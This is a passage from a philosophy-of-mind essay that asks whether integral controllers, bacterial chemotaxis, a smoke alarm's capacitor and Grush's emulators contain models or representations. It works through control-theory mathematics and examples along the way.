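Facchin's example of strong decoupling is a robot that Harvey and colleagues evolved to follow a moving target. When the target was out of range of its sensors, the robot spun round to look for it. An artificial neuron started the spinning by feeding its own noisy output back into itself. The behaviour therefore started inside the robot and concerned something absent. But nothing about the noise resembled the target or its movements, and Gładziejewski and Miłkowski say explicitly that internally driven activity is not enough without a similarity that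 the system exploits.

A robot by Bovet is harder to dismiss, and Facchin argues that its receptors meet all four conditions. The robot has a small network for each sense and another for movement. Each network compares the signal it receives with the signal that usually accompanies what the rest of the robot is doing. When the robot moves forward, for example, the visual network compares its input with the signal for an expanding scene. The difference between the two signals drives the motors. In a T-shaped maze, the robot learned to turn towards the side where it had detected a touch, and so reached a reward it had no contact with at the start.

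Facchin concludes that mere receptors can do everything that structural representations do. But he also notes that Bovet's robot behaves as if it were comparing its input with the output of a forward model, so one could just as well conclude that Bovet built a model out of receptors. A single place cell also looks much like a detector, but we can't infer from that what thousands of them do together.

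### A smoke alarm with a capacitor

Facchin anticipates this reply and answers it with an imaginary device, which starts as an ordinary smoke alarm on the ceiling. When smoke enters, it scatters light onto a sensor, which closes a switch and sounds the alarm. Fires in this building also produce heavy toxic fumes, which stay near the floor after the fire is out, where the sensor cannot detect them. An engineer therefore adds a capacitor, which stores charge, between the switch and the alarm. It charges while the fire burns, then slowly discharges and keeps the alarm ringing. A longer fire produces both more fumes and more charge, so the charge indicates the amount of fumes even though they never reach the device.

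Facchin argues that the capacitor meets the first three conditions. To meet the fourth, he adds a timer that silences the alarm unless a rise in temperature confirms that there was a fire. The capacitor now satisfies Gładziejewski's whole list. But Facchin says it is surely just a battery for the alarm, so the list does not pick out representations.

His intuition about the capacitor is less secure than it looks. If the room holds 60 cubic metres of air, a fan replaces 0.1 cubic metres a second, and the fumes mix evenly, then the fumes thin out exponentially with a time constant of 60/0.1, or 600 seconds. A 0.006-farad capacitor draining through a resistance of 100,000 ohms also loses its charge exponentially, and its time constant, the capacitance multiplied by the resistance, is also 600 seconds. Every minute, the fumes and the charge both fall to e^(−60/600), or about 90 per cent, of what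 they were a minute earlier.

The charge therefore equals the amount of fumes times a fixed number, and it still does a minute later. The capacitor meets the same structure-preserving condition as the counter, even though it receives no signal from the fumes.

The capacitor powers the alarm, but calling it a battery doesn't explain why the engineer chose that resistance. If somebody doubles the fan's speed, the alarm keeps ringing after the room is clean, and halving the resistance fixes this. The alarm's success depends on the match between the two rates of decay, just as the groove car's depends on the match between groove and course. On this evidence, the capacitor belongs with the groove and the sealed counter, not with the rods.

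Facchin replies to people who accept the capacitor as a very simple structural representation. Without the timer, the capacitor fails Gładziejewski's list, and adding the timer does not change how the capacitor works, so Facchin sees no reason why the timer should turn it into a representation. This is a good argument against the fourth condition, but not against someone who has dropped that condition, and Facchin concedes in a note that the capacitor would then qualify without the timer. He has since revised his claim in a later paper that separates four kinds of structural representation. If there are four kinds, a verdict on one need not hold for the others.

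Some readers may still feel that nothing as simple as a toy car could represent anything. Ramsey admits that his method relies partly on a judgement call about what looks recognisably like representing. Morgan finds structural representations in plants, and infers that they cannot be what distinguishes minds. He may well be right, but a plant or a smoke alarm can contain a model without having a mind. *Representation Re-construed* counts receptors as representations only in systems that people construe as organisms. That would rule out both cars, but because of how people see them rather than how they steer.

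### Which course the groove is about

The remaining question is where the match comes from, which is harder to answer for the groove than for the rods. A rod responds to whichever wall pushes it, but the groove, like the counter, fits anything with the same pattern, even a river.

In Tonneau's account, Ramsey's answer is that a model's target depends on what the model is used for. A rat's internal map may have the same structure as many things, but it represents the maze because the rat uses it to navigate the maze. Gładziejewski's second condition has the same effect, because it concerns actions towards a particular target. It also explains why the course does not represent the groove, even though each resembles the other, because it is the groove that the car uses to navigate the course.

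This works well while the car is moving. On a mirror-image course, the car has a wrong model of that course rather than a correct model of another one. On the stand, however, the car is not driving round any course, and the decoupling condition requires it to run in the target's absence. Somebody planning a trip at home knows which city the map shows, but the car has no such knowledge, so only its history can supply the target, which is the particular course the builder cut the groove to fit.

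## Integral controllers and bacteria: the internal model principle

Control theorists have proved that, under certain conditions, a controller that cancels disturbances perfectly must contain a model of whatever generates them. They call this the internal model principle. The simplest such model, much plainer than the groove in the toy car, is a stored number that stays the same until an error changes it. Most industrial controllers contain one, and the bacterium *Escherichia coli* apparently does too. One can accept the mathematics and still doubt that a stored number is a model of anything.

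### Proportional and integral control

A heater keeps a room at its setpoint until somebody leaves a window ajar and the room starts losing extra heat at a constant rate d. Write x for how many degrees the room is above the setpoint, and u for the extra power that the heater supplies in response. With suitable units, and time in hours, the room obeys

x' = −x + u − d

The −x is there because a colder room loses less heat through its walls. If the heater does nothing, x settles at −d. With d = 2, the room ends up 2 degrees too cold.

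In proportional control, the extra power is a fixed multiple of the error: u = −Kx, where K is the gain. Once the temperature has settled, x' is zero, and therefore

x = −d/(1 + K)

A gain of 9 leaves the room 0.2 degrees cold, and a gain of 99 leaves it 0.02 degrees cold. No gain brings the error to zero, because this heater supplies extra power only while there is an error. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, notes that error feedback alone can reduce the final error only if the gain is high. In a real heating system, where heat takes time to reach the thermometer, a very high gain also makes the temperature swing up and down.

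An integral controller adds up the error over time. Write z for the running total and let the heater supply u = z, where

z' = −kx

While the room is below its setpoint, z grows. z can stop changing only when x is zero, and by the room's equation z must then equal d. The room therefore returns exactly to its setpoint, and the heater supplies the 2 units that escape through the window. If k is 0.25, the room is coldest two hours after the window opens, at about 1.5 degrees below the setpoint. After ten hours it is about 0.1 degrees below, and z has reached 1.9.

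z ends up matching the heat lost through the window, even though no sensor faces it. In *Regulation without calibration*, Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues (2025) call integral control the clearest success of regulation theory and point out that the integrator requires no calibration.

### Deriving the general condition

A transfer function is a component's differential equation rewritten as a fraction in a variable s, where multiplying by s stands for differentiating and dividing by s for integrating. The room's transfer function is 1/(s + 1), the proportional controller's is K, and the integral controller's is k/s. A pole is a value of s that makes the denominator zero, and each pole corresponds to a signal the component can produce without input. A pole at 0 gives a constant, a pole at −1 gives a signal that dies away, and a pair of poles at ±iω gives a sine wave of frequency ω.

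Write the controller's transfer function as N(s)/M(s). The constant heat loss becomes d/s. Following the signals round the loop gives the room's shortfall, E(s), as

E(s) = [M(s) / ((s + 1)M(s) + N(s))] · (d/s)

By the final value theorem, an error that settles down settles at the limit of sE(s) as s goes to 0. Here that is

d · M(0) / (M(0) + N(0))

For the proportional controller, M is 1 and N is K, so the formula gives d/(1 + K) again. For the integral controller, M is s, so M(0) is zero and so is the final error. In general, the final error is zero for every d only if M(0) is zero, so the controller must have a pole at 0, which means it must contain an integrator.

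Now suppose somebody shuts the window, but the heat loss rises and falls once a day with the outside temperature. The disturbance is a sine wave with ω = 2π/24, or about 0.26 per hour, and its transform has s² + ω² in the denominator. The final value theorem does not apply to an error that may oscillate forever, but we can still calculate E(s) in the same way. Unless M(s) contains the factor s² + ω², the poles at ±iω remain in E(s) and the temperature keeps oscillating. If the heat loss varies by 2 units either way, the room temperature varies by about 1.6 degrees either way with the integral controller, compared with about 1.9 degrees with no controller.

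A controller with the transfer function s/(s² + ω²) removes the swing completely. It contains a 24-hour oscillator, which keeps running when the error is zero and supplies heat in step with the loss.

Żak's course handout *The Internal Model Principle* (2018) gives the general rule for a controller that must follow a changing setpoint. The loop must be stable, and the denominator of the setpoint's transform must divide the product of the plant's and controller's denominators. In one example, the plant is 1/(s + 2) and the setpoint rises by one unit per unit of time. A single integrator, which is enough for a constant setpoint, leaves a permanent error of 2. Two integrators in series, 1/s², satisfy the divisibility condition but make the loop unstable, so containing the right model is not enough. Changing the controller to (2s + 1)/s² would restore stability.

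The plant's denominator also counts, so the plant can supply the model. For example, the angle of a motor-driven dial is the integral of the motor's speed. If nothing else pushes on the dial, proportional control brings it exactly to a fixed setting, and the controller needs no model because the dial is already the integrator.

### Francis and Wonham's theorem

Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, proved a result of this kind for linear systems with any number of inputs and outputs, and published a further paper on the principle in 1976. The theorem has three premises:

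1. The closed loop is stable.
2. Regulation is perfect, meaning that the error goes to zero for every signal the controller has to deal with.
3. Both of these remain true when the system's parameters change slightly, for example because the heater becomes a little weaker.

It follows that the controller must receive the regulated quantity as feedback, and that the loop must contain a model of the process that generates the outside signals. A controller that regulates several quantities needs several copies of this model.

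Control theorists call the outside process the exosystem. For the open window it is d' = 0, and for the daily cycle it is an oscillator. The controller models the exosystem, not the plant. Nothing in z' = −kx describes the room, and the same controller would work in a room that lost heat through its walls twice as fast. The controller's model thus differs from the forward models of neuroscience, which predict what the plant will do, and from the model in the good regulator theorem of 1970, which is supposed to represent the system being regulated.

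The third premise is essential. Suppose an engineer puts a heat-flow sensor in the window and makes the heater supply exactly what the sensor measures, so that u = d. The room stays at its setpoint whether the loss is constant, cyclical or completely irregular, even though the controller contains only a detector, with no integrator or oscillator. But if the heater ages and delivers only 90 per cent of the power it should, the room stays 0.2 degrees below its setpoint. With the same ageing heater, an integral controller raises z to about 2.2, so the heater again supplies 2 units and the error disappears.

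Sontag's *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* gives a more extreme case. A system whose output is zero for every input regulates perfectly, but it does not need to contain anything that could generate the input. The internal model principle therefore needs a further premise to exclude such systems.

The ageing heater also complicates the idea that z represents the heat loss. After the heater weakens, z is 2.2 although the loss is still 2. Instead, z matches the setting that cancels the disturbance, given the heater's present condition.

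### The abstract principle

The same reasoning works without differential equations. Suppose the extra heat loss repeats every three hours, strong in the first hour, weak in the second and absent in the third. The controller receives only the error. Once it keeps the room exactly at the setpoint, the error is zero in all three hours, so its input doesn't indicate which hour it is. It still has to supply a different amount of heat in each hour, so it must step through at least three internal states, like the sealed counter beside the gate.

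Wonham's abstract principle generalises this example, using only sets and functions. He published a first version in 1976, and he and Hepburn later extended the principle to nonlinear systems. The abstract version makes four assumptions:

1. Wherever the whole system starts, it ends up in a settled regime in which each state of the exosystem goes with exactly one state of the controller and plant.
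2. In that regime, the error is zero.
3. While the error is zero, the controller's next state depends only on its present state.
4. Two different states of the exosystem do not lead to the same sequence of controller states for ever.

The core of the proof is short. Write f(e) for the controller's state when the settled exosystem is in state e. One tick later, the exosystem is in next(e), so the controller must be in f(next(e)). But by the third assumption the controller got there by its own rule, next'. Therefore

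f(next(e)) = next'(f(e))

which is the equation that the counter satisfied. If f paired two exosystem states with the same controller state, the controller would go through the same sequence after both, which the fourth assumption rules out. So the controller contains a faithful copy of the exosystem's dynamics.

In *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, an online post, a graduate student reports that a teacher called the internal model principle trivial. The student suggests that the linear version merely shows one notion of "containing a model" to be equivalent to another. Francis and Wonham's theorem does rely heavily on its third assumption, which gives the controller a rule of its own. But it draws a conclusion about what is in the loop from premises about how well the controller performs. An engineer who finds that a sealed controller removes the daily swing completely,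 even as the heater ages, has therefore learned something about the controller's contents.

### Baltieri and colleagues' definition of a model

Baltieri and colleagues consider all but one part of this argument easy to defend. They define a model as a map from the states of one system to the states of another that preserves the dynamics and is surjective, meaning that every state of the second system corresponds to at least one state of the first.

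Three of their assumptions are enough to show that the controller models the whole settled system, including the environment, the plant and the controller itself. The first describes how these parts are connected, the second is that the system reaches its target and stays there, and the third is that the controller then runs by itself. To show that the controller models the environment alone, they must also assume that each settled state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system. They call this assumption strong and hard to motivate in practice. A ceiling fan in the heated room violates it, because the fan turns without affecting the average temperature, so the same heat loss can occur with the fan at any angle. An engineer could leave the fan out of the description of the plant, but the theorem would then apply only because of that choice.

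The weaker conclusion also has a problem, because a system can model a whole just by being part of it. A wall clock that nobody looks at meets the definition of a model of the building it hangs in, since the required map ignores everything in the building except the clock. Baltieri and colleagues call a model trivial when it and the rest of the system run independently, so that knowing the state of one gives no information about the other. The heater's integrator is better than the clock because its settled value depends on how much heat is escaping.

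They also consider the third assumption strong. If the temperature fluctuates at random and the controller only has to keep it within a margin, the controller must keep reacting to the fluctuations and never runs by itself. Real heaters work this way, so the theorem describes an ideal that these heaters approach.

Baltieri and colleagues then connect these models with Bayesian reasoning, in which an observer starts with a prior belief and revises it after each observation. They prove that if a controller has a model in their sense, and neither it nor its target takes inputs, it can be interpreted as a Bayesian reasoner tracking a hidden state. Each controller state stands for the set of outside states that the map pairs with it, without assigning them probabilities. For example, we could interpret the counter's 0 as the belief that the light is red and its 1 as the belief that it is green.

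The interpretation is consistent, but for a given prior, the reasoner reaches the same posterior belief whatever it observes. A Kalman filter, by contrast, uses each measurement to correct its prediction. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that the control theorists' definition is too restrictive from a Bayesian point of view.

The theorem covers what happens after the room has settled. Before then, the integral controller found the value of d only by responding to errors. Sontag suggests thinking of the internal model as making its "best guess" of the outside signal from the size of the error, which fits this earlier period better.

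*An Internal Model Principle For Robots* proves a related result for a robot with no target to reach. Suppose any two series of motor commands that lead to the same internal state also lead to the same sensor reading. If the robot can also get from any combined state of itself and its environment to any other, then its internal states match the environment's in both their sensor readings and the way commands change them.

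### How *E. coli* adapts

*E. coli* swims in fairly straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that turn it in a random direction. When the concentration of an attractant such as the amino acid aspartate rises, the cell tumbles less often, so it travels further in directions that lead towards food. If the concentration then stays constant, the tumbling rate gradually returns to its original level. This return, called adaptation, leaves the cell ready to respond to a further rise.

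Active receptors in the cell's membrane promote tumbling, and attractant makes the receptors less active. The cell can make them more active again by attaching chemical tags called methyl groups. The enzyme CheR adds these tags, and the enzyme CheB removes them. Precise adaptation relies on these two enzymes, according to *Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli* (Hansen, Endres and Wingreen, 2008).

Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, asked how sensitive such networks are to variations in their biochemistry. In their model of chemotaxis, CheB removes methyl groups only from active receptors, while CheR adds them to active and inactive receptors alike. In a simplified version, write m for the average number of methyl groups on a receptor and A for the receptors' activity. Then

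m' = R − B·A

where R is the rate at which CheR adds groups, and B measures how strongly CheB removes them. Methylation can stop changing only when A equals R/B, and this value does not depend on the amount of attractant. Writing A* for R/B turns the equation into

m' = B(A* − A)

This has the same form as the heater's z' = −kx. The methylation level adds up the difference between the activity and its target.

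Suppose the activity is m/(1 + L), where L is the concentration of attractant, and let R be 0.1 and B be 0.3 per minute. The target is then 1/3. When L is 1, m settles at 2/3. If L jumps to 3, the activity falls to 1/6 and the cell tumbles less. Methylation then rises until m reaches 4/3, which brings the activity back to 1/3. If the cell had half as much CheB, its settled activity would be 2/3 and adaptation would take twice as long, but the activity would still return to exactly 2/3 after a change in attractant.

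The result depends on CheB acting only on active receptors. If CheB removed methyl groups from all receptors, the equation would be m' = R − B·m, and methylation would settle at R/B at any concentration of attractant. Activity would then fall when attractant was added and would not recover.

Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999) tested the model's prediction by changing the concentrations of the chemotaxis proteins in living cells. The cells' steady-state behaviour and adaptation time varied strongly, but the precision of adaptation did not. In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) analysed Barkai and Leibler's model mathematically and traced this robustness to integral feedback.

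Other bacteria may keep more quantities constant in this way than *E. coli* does. *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis* compares *E. coli* with *Bacillus subtilis*, which has two additional feedback loops. In a model of *B. subtilis*, the steady-state level of the signalling molecule that controls the motor also changes little when the amounts of CheR and CheB change.

An integrator has to hold its value, which is difficult for a chemical one because cells continually break molecules down. *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations of protein level* explains that a molecule's concentration can serve as an integral if the cell removes the molecule at a rate that doesn't depend on its concentration. Otherwise the integrator leaks, as the heater would if its z lost 5 per cent of its value every hour. The room would then stay a third of a degree too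 cold, the same error as under proportional control with a gain of 5.

Bacterial adaptation isn't always exact either. Neumann, Vladimirov and colleagues (2014), in *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, found that it becomes less precise at higher concentrations of attractant. We can therefore deduce what an ideal bacterium must contain from a theorem that assumes perfect regulation, but the theorem is only suggestive about real bacteria.

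### Sontag's theorem

Francis and Wonham's theorem is hard to apply to a cell because it assumes that somebody has already divided the system into a controller and a plant. It also assumes a stronger form of robustness than any Alon and colleagues measured. Sontag points out that the cell would have to adapt perfectly even if arbitrary new connections ran directly from the attractant to the motor, which seems difficult to check in the laboratory.

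Sontag replaces robustness with signal detection, meaning that the output must respond to sudden changes in the input. This suits bacteria better than machines, because a bacterium needs to respond to a change in concentration before returning to normal, while a car's suspension should ideally not respond to a bump. He proves that if such a system adapts to a class of signals and meets some technical conditions, we can divide it mathematically into two parts. One of them receives only the system's output, and can generate every signal in the class while the output is zero.

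The heater shows how the proof works in the linear case. The overall transfer function from heat loss to room temperature is −s/(s² + s + k). The s on top shows that a constant loss has no lasting effect. Dividing the bottom by the top, we get

(s² + s + k)/s = (s + 1) + k/s

The first term describes the room, and the second describes the integral controller. So someone who knew only how the temperature responded to the heat loss could infer that the system behaves as if it had an integrator in its feedback loop.

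The integrator need not be a separate component, however. Sontag applies his analysis to a model of *E. coli* with two variables, the concentrations of receptors with and without attractant bound. Neither is an integrator by itself, but their sum changes at a rate equal to the output, which is the difference between the receptors' normal and present activity. The integrator in this model is therefore the total concentration of receptors.

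### Whether a stored number is a model

So, under the right conditions, a system that adapts perfectly to constant signals contains something that can generate them. It is less clear whether that counts as a model.

The best argument that the integrator contains a model is that it belongs to the same family as the 24-hour oscillator. The oscillator stays in step with the heat loss by its own rule, just as the sealed counter did with the light, and the same theorem requires both the oscillator and the integrator. Over a single day, an oscillator with a period of a thousand years would be almost indistinguishable from an integrator. If the oscillator contains a model of its exosystem, it seems arbitrary to say that the integrator doesn't. The integrator also keeps the heater running at the right power when the error signal is zero, which a detector can't do. This takes more than doing nothing,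 because a leaky integrator's output decays when the error is zero.

However, the structure-preserving condition rules out no pairing here. A constant disturbance doesn't change, so next(d) = d, and neither does an integrator with no error, so next'(z) = z. The equation f(next(d)) = next'(f(d)) then becomes f(d) = f(d), which is true for any f. We could pair a heat loss of 2 with a stored value of 7, and a loss of 3 with a stored value of 1, and the equation would still hold. A number written on a wall would also satisfy the condition for constant disturbances, because it doesn't change either. For the traffic light, by contrast, three of the six pairings failed.

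The integrator also needs no calibration, which supports the same conclusion. It fits every constant disturbance because it records nothing about any particular one until the errors arrive. By contrast, a builder has to cut the toy car's groove to fit a course, and an engineer has to set the oscillator's period to match the day. If the oscillator ran at 24 hours and the heat loss at 25, the temperature of the room in the earlier example would keep swinging by about 0.04 degrees. Sepulchre and colleagues consider it unrealistic to require an exact copy in practice. The usual remedy is to let the controller adjust its own settings as it runs, but it then needs a way to hold each setting steady, which they describe with the same equation as the integrator.

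An integral controller fails when the setpoint rises steadily, as Żak's example shows. One could reply that the integrator therefore embodies an assumption, which can be false, that the disturbance will not change. But a slow thermometer also fails when the temperature keeps rising, and nobody would say that it models the temperature as constant.

*Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* points out that an integral feedback system can also be described as a differentiator combined with a filter that removes fast fluctuations. On this description, the cell measures how quickly the attractant's concentration is changing, and its methylation level records the recent past. This explains why adaptation helps a swimming cell without referring to a model of constant concentrations.

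It therefore seems better to call the integrator a memory and to keep "model" for cases like the oscillator, where the internal rule has to match something specific about the world. The thousand-year oscillator shows that there is no sharp boundary between the two. But we should expect it to be hard to tell from a memory over a day, because it has very little to match in that time.

### The five questions

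1. Correspondence: yes, after a delay. The integrator settles at whatever value cancels the heat loss, and methylation settles at whatever level offsets the attractant.
2. Use: yes. The integrator sets the heater's power, and methylation changes the receptors' activity.
3. Decoupling: yes, but only in the sense that the value stays put. If somebody disconnects the thermometer so that the controller receives a steady error of zero, z stays at 2 and the room stays at its setpoint. If somebody then shuts the window, the room becomes 2 degrees too warm and z doesn't change.
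4. Error: a wrong value produces an error signal that corrects it, as long as the sensor works. If the thermometer reads half a degree too high, the room stays half a degree cold and the controller registers nothing wrong. Nor can the controller correct its own rule. When the heat loss starts to follow a daily cycle, the integrator keeps chasing it and does not turn into an oscillator.
5. Source of the match: the feedback loop produces the match between the stored value and the disturbance, without help from an observer. In Sontag's bacterial example, a mathematician has to add two concentrations together to find the integrator, but their sum follows its rule whether or not anybody adds them.

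## Grush's emulator: a forward model that can run without the body

An integral controller corrects an error only after it appears. This works for heating a room, which takes hours to cool. But an arm can finish a reach in under a second, and signals about its position take time to travel from the muscles and joints to the brain. Grush (2004), in *The emulation theory of representation*, argues that the brain deals with this delay by keeping a forward model of the body and driving it with efference copies, which are copies of the commands it sends to the muscles. He calls such a forward model an emulator. He also argues that the brain can run the emulator while the body stays still, and that people experience the result as imagery.

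### Late and noisy feedback

Suppose a hand has to move 20 centimetres. At each time step, the controller commands a movement of half the distance that remains according to its feedback. If the feedback is immediate, the hand moves to 10 centimetres, then 15, then 17.5, and keeps approaching the target.

If the feedback arrives two ticks late, the controller receives the starting position for the first three ticks. It therefore commands 10 centimetres each time, and the hand is already at 30 when the first feedback showing movement arrives. The hand continues to 35, swings back to less than 9, and takes many more ticks to settle.

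A more cautious controller that commands a seventh of the remaining distance instead of half keeps the hand from overshooting, but takes nine ticks to bring it within 2.5 centimetres of the target. With immediate feedback, the original controller takes three ticks.

Feedback is also noisy. Muscles twitch, so the arm doesn't do exactly what the command specifies, and the sensors in the muscles and tendons add errors of their own.

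### Pseudo-closed-loop control

Grush starts with a simple remedy for the delay, taken from the neuroscientist Masao Ito. The controller sends its command to the arm and an efference copy to the emulator. The emulator turns the copy into the sensory signal that the arm should produce, and the controller uses this mock signal as its feedback. This is called pseudo-closed-loop control.

In the example, the controller commands 10 centimetres and the emulator immediately returns a position of 10, so the next command is for 5. The hand approaches the target just as it did with immediate feedback. Grush pointed out in his 2002 paper that the emulator helps only if its loop is shorter than the loop through the body. In *The role of "prespecification" in an embodied cognition*, a commentary published with Grush's article, Jordan (2004) says the loop between the cortex and the cerebellum takes 10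 to 20 milliseconds, less than the loop through the spinal cord.

The drawback is that nothing checks the emulator against the body. If tired muscles move the hand only 90 per cent as far as the commands specify, the hand stops at 18 centimetres while the emulator predicts 20. Bodies also change more slowly, as limbs grow and muscles strengthen. Grush calls this plant drift and says an emulator must be able to adjust to it. Even so, he considers the scheme too simple to explain real biological systems.

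### The emulator inside a Kalman filter

The engineer Rudolf Kalman published a method in 1960 for combining predictions with measurements. Grush compares this method, the Kalman filter, to the work of a ship's navigation team. The team predicts the ship's current position from its last known position, engine speed and rudder angle. It then takes bearings on landmarks or stars and combines them with the prediction to estimate where the ship is. The prediction gets more weight in calm water with poor bearings, and less in strong currents with good bearings.

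For a single quantity, such as the position of the hand, the filter first makes a prediction p and works out the variance of that prediction, P, which measures its uncertainty:

p = a·s + u

P = a²·S + Q

Here s is the last estimate of the position, S is the variance of that estimate, and u is the movement specified in the efference copy. Q is the variance that twitches and other disturbances add. The constant a describes how the position changes without a command, and equals 1 for a hand that stays where it is.

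The filter then corrects the prediction with a sensor reading y, whose noise has variance R:

K = P / (P + R)

new estimate = p + K(y − p)

new variance = (1 − K)P

K is the Kalman gain. It sets how much of the difference between the reading and the prediction the filter adds to the prediction.

Suppose the last estimate was 8 centimetres, with a variance of 3. The command is to move 2 centimetres, and disturbances add a variance of 1, so the prediction is 10, with a variance of 4. The sensors read 13, with a variance of 12. The gain is 4/(4 + 12), or 0.25, so the new estimate is 10 + 0.25 × (13 − 10) = 10.75 centimetres.

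The variance of the new estimate is 0.75 × 4 = 3, the same as before, so the gain will be 0.25 at the next tick too. The typical error of the estimate is the square root of 3, about 1.7 centimetres, compared with about 3.5 centimetres for the sensors alone.

If the gain is fixed at 1, the new estimate always equals the reading and the prediction has no effect, as in ordinary feedback control. If the gain is fixed at 0, the new estimate always equals the prediction, and the emulator is driven only by its own rule and the efference copies, as in pseudo-closed-loop control. Its errors then accumulate. Even if the starting position is exactly right, the variance grows by 1 at every tick, so after 25 ticks the typical error is 5 centimetres, which is worse than a single raw reading.

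The filter can also use late readings. If a reading is two ticks old, the filter corrects its estimate of where the hand was then and reruns the forward model on the two commands the controller has sent since.

### Lookup tables and articulated emulators

An emulator could be a large lookup table that stores earlier commands and the sensory signals that followed them. Given a new command, it finds the closest entry and returns the signal stored there. Grush contrasts this with what he calls an articulated emulator, which has a component for each significant variable of the body. These components affect one another as the variables do. For example, one group of neurons might fire faster as the angle of the elbow increases, and excite a second group whose firing rate corresponds to the arm's rotational inertia. The first group excites the second because a straighter arm is harder to swing.

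For an arm with three joints, a table that distinguished only ten angles, ten speeds and ten commands at each joint would have a billion rows. An articulated emulator would need components for nine quantities and the connections between them.

Grush says that how the emulator produces its predictions doesn't matter for control. He adds that it matters for other purposes, that evidence must settle which kind of emulator the brain has, and that he will assume something like the articulated kind. His claim about control fits poorly with the structural account of models, on which the groove in the toy car counted as a model because its layout matched the course and the car steered by that layout. If two emulators make the same predictions but only one shares the arm's structure, success at control cannot show that the brain contains a model.

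The conflict is less sharp than it looks, because a table can have structure too. The sealed counter beside the gate amounts to a lookup table with three rows: 1 follows 0, 2 follows 1, and 0 follows 2. Suppose each row of an arm's table gives the state that follows a particular state and command, and the emulator looks up each result in turn. The table then satisfies the same condition as the counter, with the command u added:

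f(next(x, u)) = next'(f(x), u)

Such a table models the order in which the arm's states follow one another, but not how the elbow's angle and the arm's inertia produce that order, because nothing in it corresponds to either of them separately. If somebody picked up a hammer, an articulated emulator could update all its predictions by changing one value, the weight in the hand, while the table would have to relearn its rows from experience.

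Calvo Garzón (2004), in *Issues of implementation matter for representation*, argues that whether Grush has a theory of representation or only a theory of applied forces depends on how the emulator works. He says that the states of a moving body change continuously, but thoughts can jump from one content to another, and Grush hopes to extend his theory to reasoning and language. Calvo Garzón doubts that the brain uses lookup tables. But he also thinks that an emulator whose states could jump might do no more than turn sensory inputs into neural outputs, which forces could also do. This resembles Chemero's challenge about the governor, but Grush can say more in reply. An explanation in terms of forces can describe how the emulator's components act on one another. To explain why the hand reaches its target, it must also include the fact that the components interact as the arm's variables do.

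Stein (2004), in *If emulation is representation, does detail matter?*, suggests that an emulator needs only the details that matter to the behaviour it supports. She describes Maja Mataric's robot Toto, which found its way around a laboratory using memories as coarse as "corridor" and "wall left". Webb (2004), in *Small brains and minimalist emulation*, shows that in the extreme case, where the command is just to reach a goal and the prediction is just that the system will reach it, the emulator only has to copy the goal.

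### Presentations and representations

In 1997, Grush distinguished presentations, which only carry information about a target, from representations, which a system can use off-line. The purpose of off-line use is "to try out possible actions", a phrase quoted in Bechtel's lecture slides *Representation 1*.

Grush's example is a chess player with a second board. While she copies every move onto it, the second board carries information about the game and is a presentation. Then she moves a knight on it to see how her opponent might reply. The board now shows a position that could arise in the game, and she examines that position in place of the real one, so the board has become a representation.

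The same pieces do both jobs, which fits Grush's claim that representation depends on how a system uses something, not on what causes it or what information it carries. But the board holds only positions. The player supplies the rules, and the pieces don't prevent her from moving a knight like a bishop. An emulator must also contain the rules, or it could not predict what a command would do.

A second set of slides, *Representation II*, asks what would correspond to the second board in a system that controls movement. One answer is to run a Kalman filter with the gain set to 0, keep the command from reaching the muscles, and let the controller read the estimates as they change.

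In a 1999 paper, Andy Clark and Grush treated decoupling as the minimum requirement for representation, meaning that an internal state must be able to stand in for its target without current input from it. This requirement is weaker than being able to try out moves internally, so an emulator that only bridges the delay in feedback would qualify, even in an animal that never plans.

### Murphy

Murphy is a robot arm that Bartlett Mel described in 1988. It has a shoulder, an elbow and a wrist that all move in a single plane. A camera films the arm and its workspace and sends the image to a grid of 64 by 64 units, one for each pixel. Murphy's task is to bring its hand to a target without touching obstacles.

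At first Murphy works by trial and error, and often has to back out of a dead end. Meanwhile, each unit in the grid receives the camera signal, input from its neighbours and a copy of the motor command. The grid gradually learns which image follows each combination of image and command.

Murphy can then solve the problem without moving. It takes in one image of the workspace, disconnects the camera and the arm, and sends its commands only to the grid. The image of the arm moves across the grid, runs into images of obstacles, backs up and tries another way. When it finds a clear path, Murphy reconnects the arm and carries out the whole movement in one go. Unlike the second chessboard, the grid contains the rules, and Grush reasonably takes it to be an emulator, though Mel did not describe this in terms of control theory.

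However, the grid emulates the image, not the arm. It has no component for the elbow, and a pixel that belongs to the hand at one moment can belong to an obstacle at the next. Grush calls this a modal emulator because it is tied to one sense. An amodal emulator would track the body and the objects around it, and the system could work out from these what the camera should show. For Murphy's arm, it could hold three joint angles instead of 4,096 pixels. It could also track something out of view, such as a predator behind a rock.

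Wexler (2004), in *Two distinctions concerning emulators*, doubts that modal emulators are much use outside special cases. An object's image only rotates when the object turns about the line of sight, but turning about any other axis changes the image's shape and brings hidden parts into view. Predicting those changes requires the object's three-dimensional shape as well as the image and the command. This is largely not a problem for Murphy, because its arm stays in one plane. Wexler suggests that the brain's predictors may all be amodal, which would make them more like articulated emulators than Murphy's grid.

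### Motor and visual imagery

Grush thinks that people imagine moving much as Murphy plans. The brain's motor areas issue a command, but something prevents it from moving the body. Efference copies of the command still drive the emulator, but sensory signals no longer correct it. The emulator's output then replaces the feeling of movement.

Grush contrasts this with the simulation theory, which holds that activity in the motor areas is enough to produce imagery. On that theory, he says, a pilot could get instrument readings by moving her hands and feet with no aircraft or flight simulator to respond. A sequence of motor commands is different from the feeling of a moving limb, so something must convert the commands into the feeling.

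An experiment by Naito and colleagues supports Grush. Vibrating a tendon in the wrist at 83 hertz makes people feel that their wrist is bending when it isn't. *Emulation of kinesthesia during motor imagery* (Sadato and Naito, 2004) reports that people felt a greater bend if they imagined bending the wrist in the same direction, and a smaller one if they imagined bending it the other way. Imagining a movement therefore seems to produce something that can add to a bodily sensation or subtract from it. An emulator's mock signal would do this, but it isn't obvious that a motor command alone would.

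Visual imagery can depend on commands too. In a 1998 experiment by Wexler and colleagues, people rotated shapes in their minds while twisting a handle. They did much better when both rotations went the same way. But as Grush points out, the command alone cannot determine the image. The image also depends on the emulator's state, because the same imagined twist turns a "b" into a rotated "b" and a "d" into a rotated "d".

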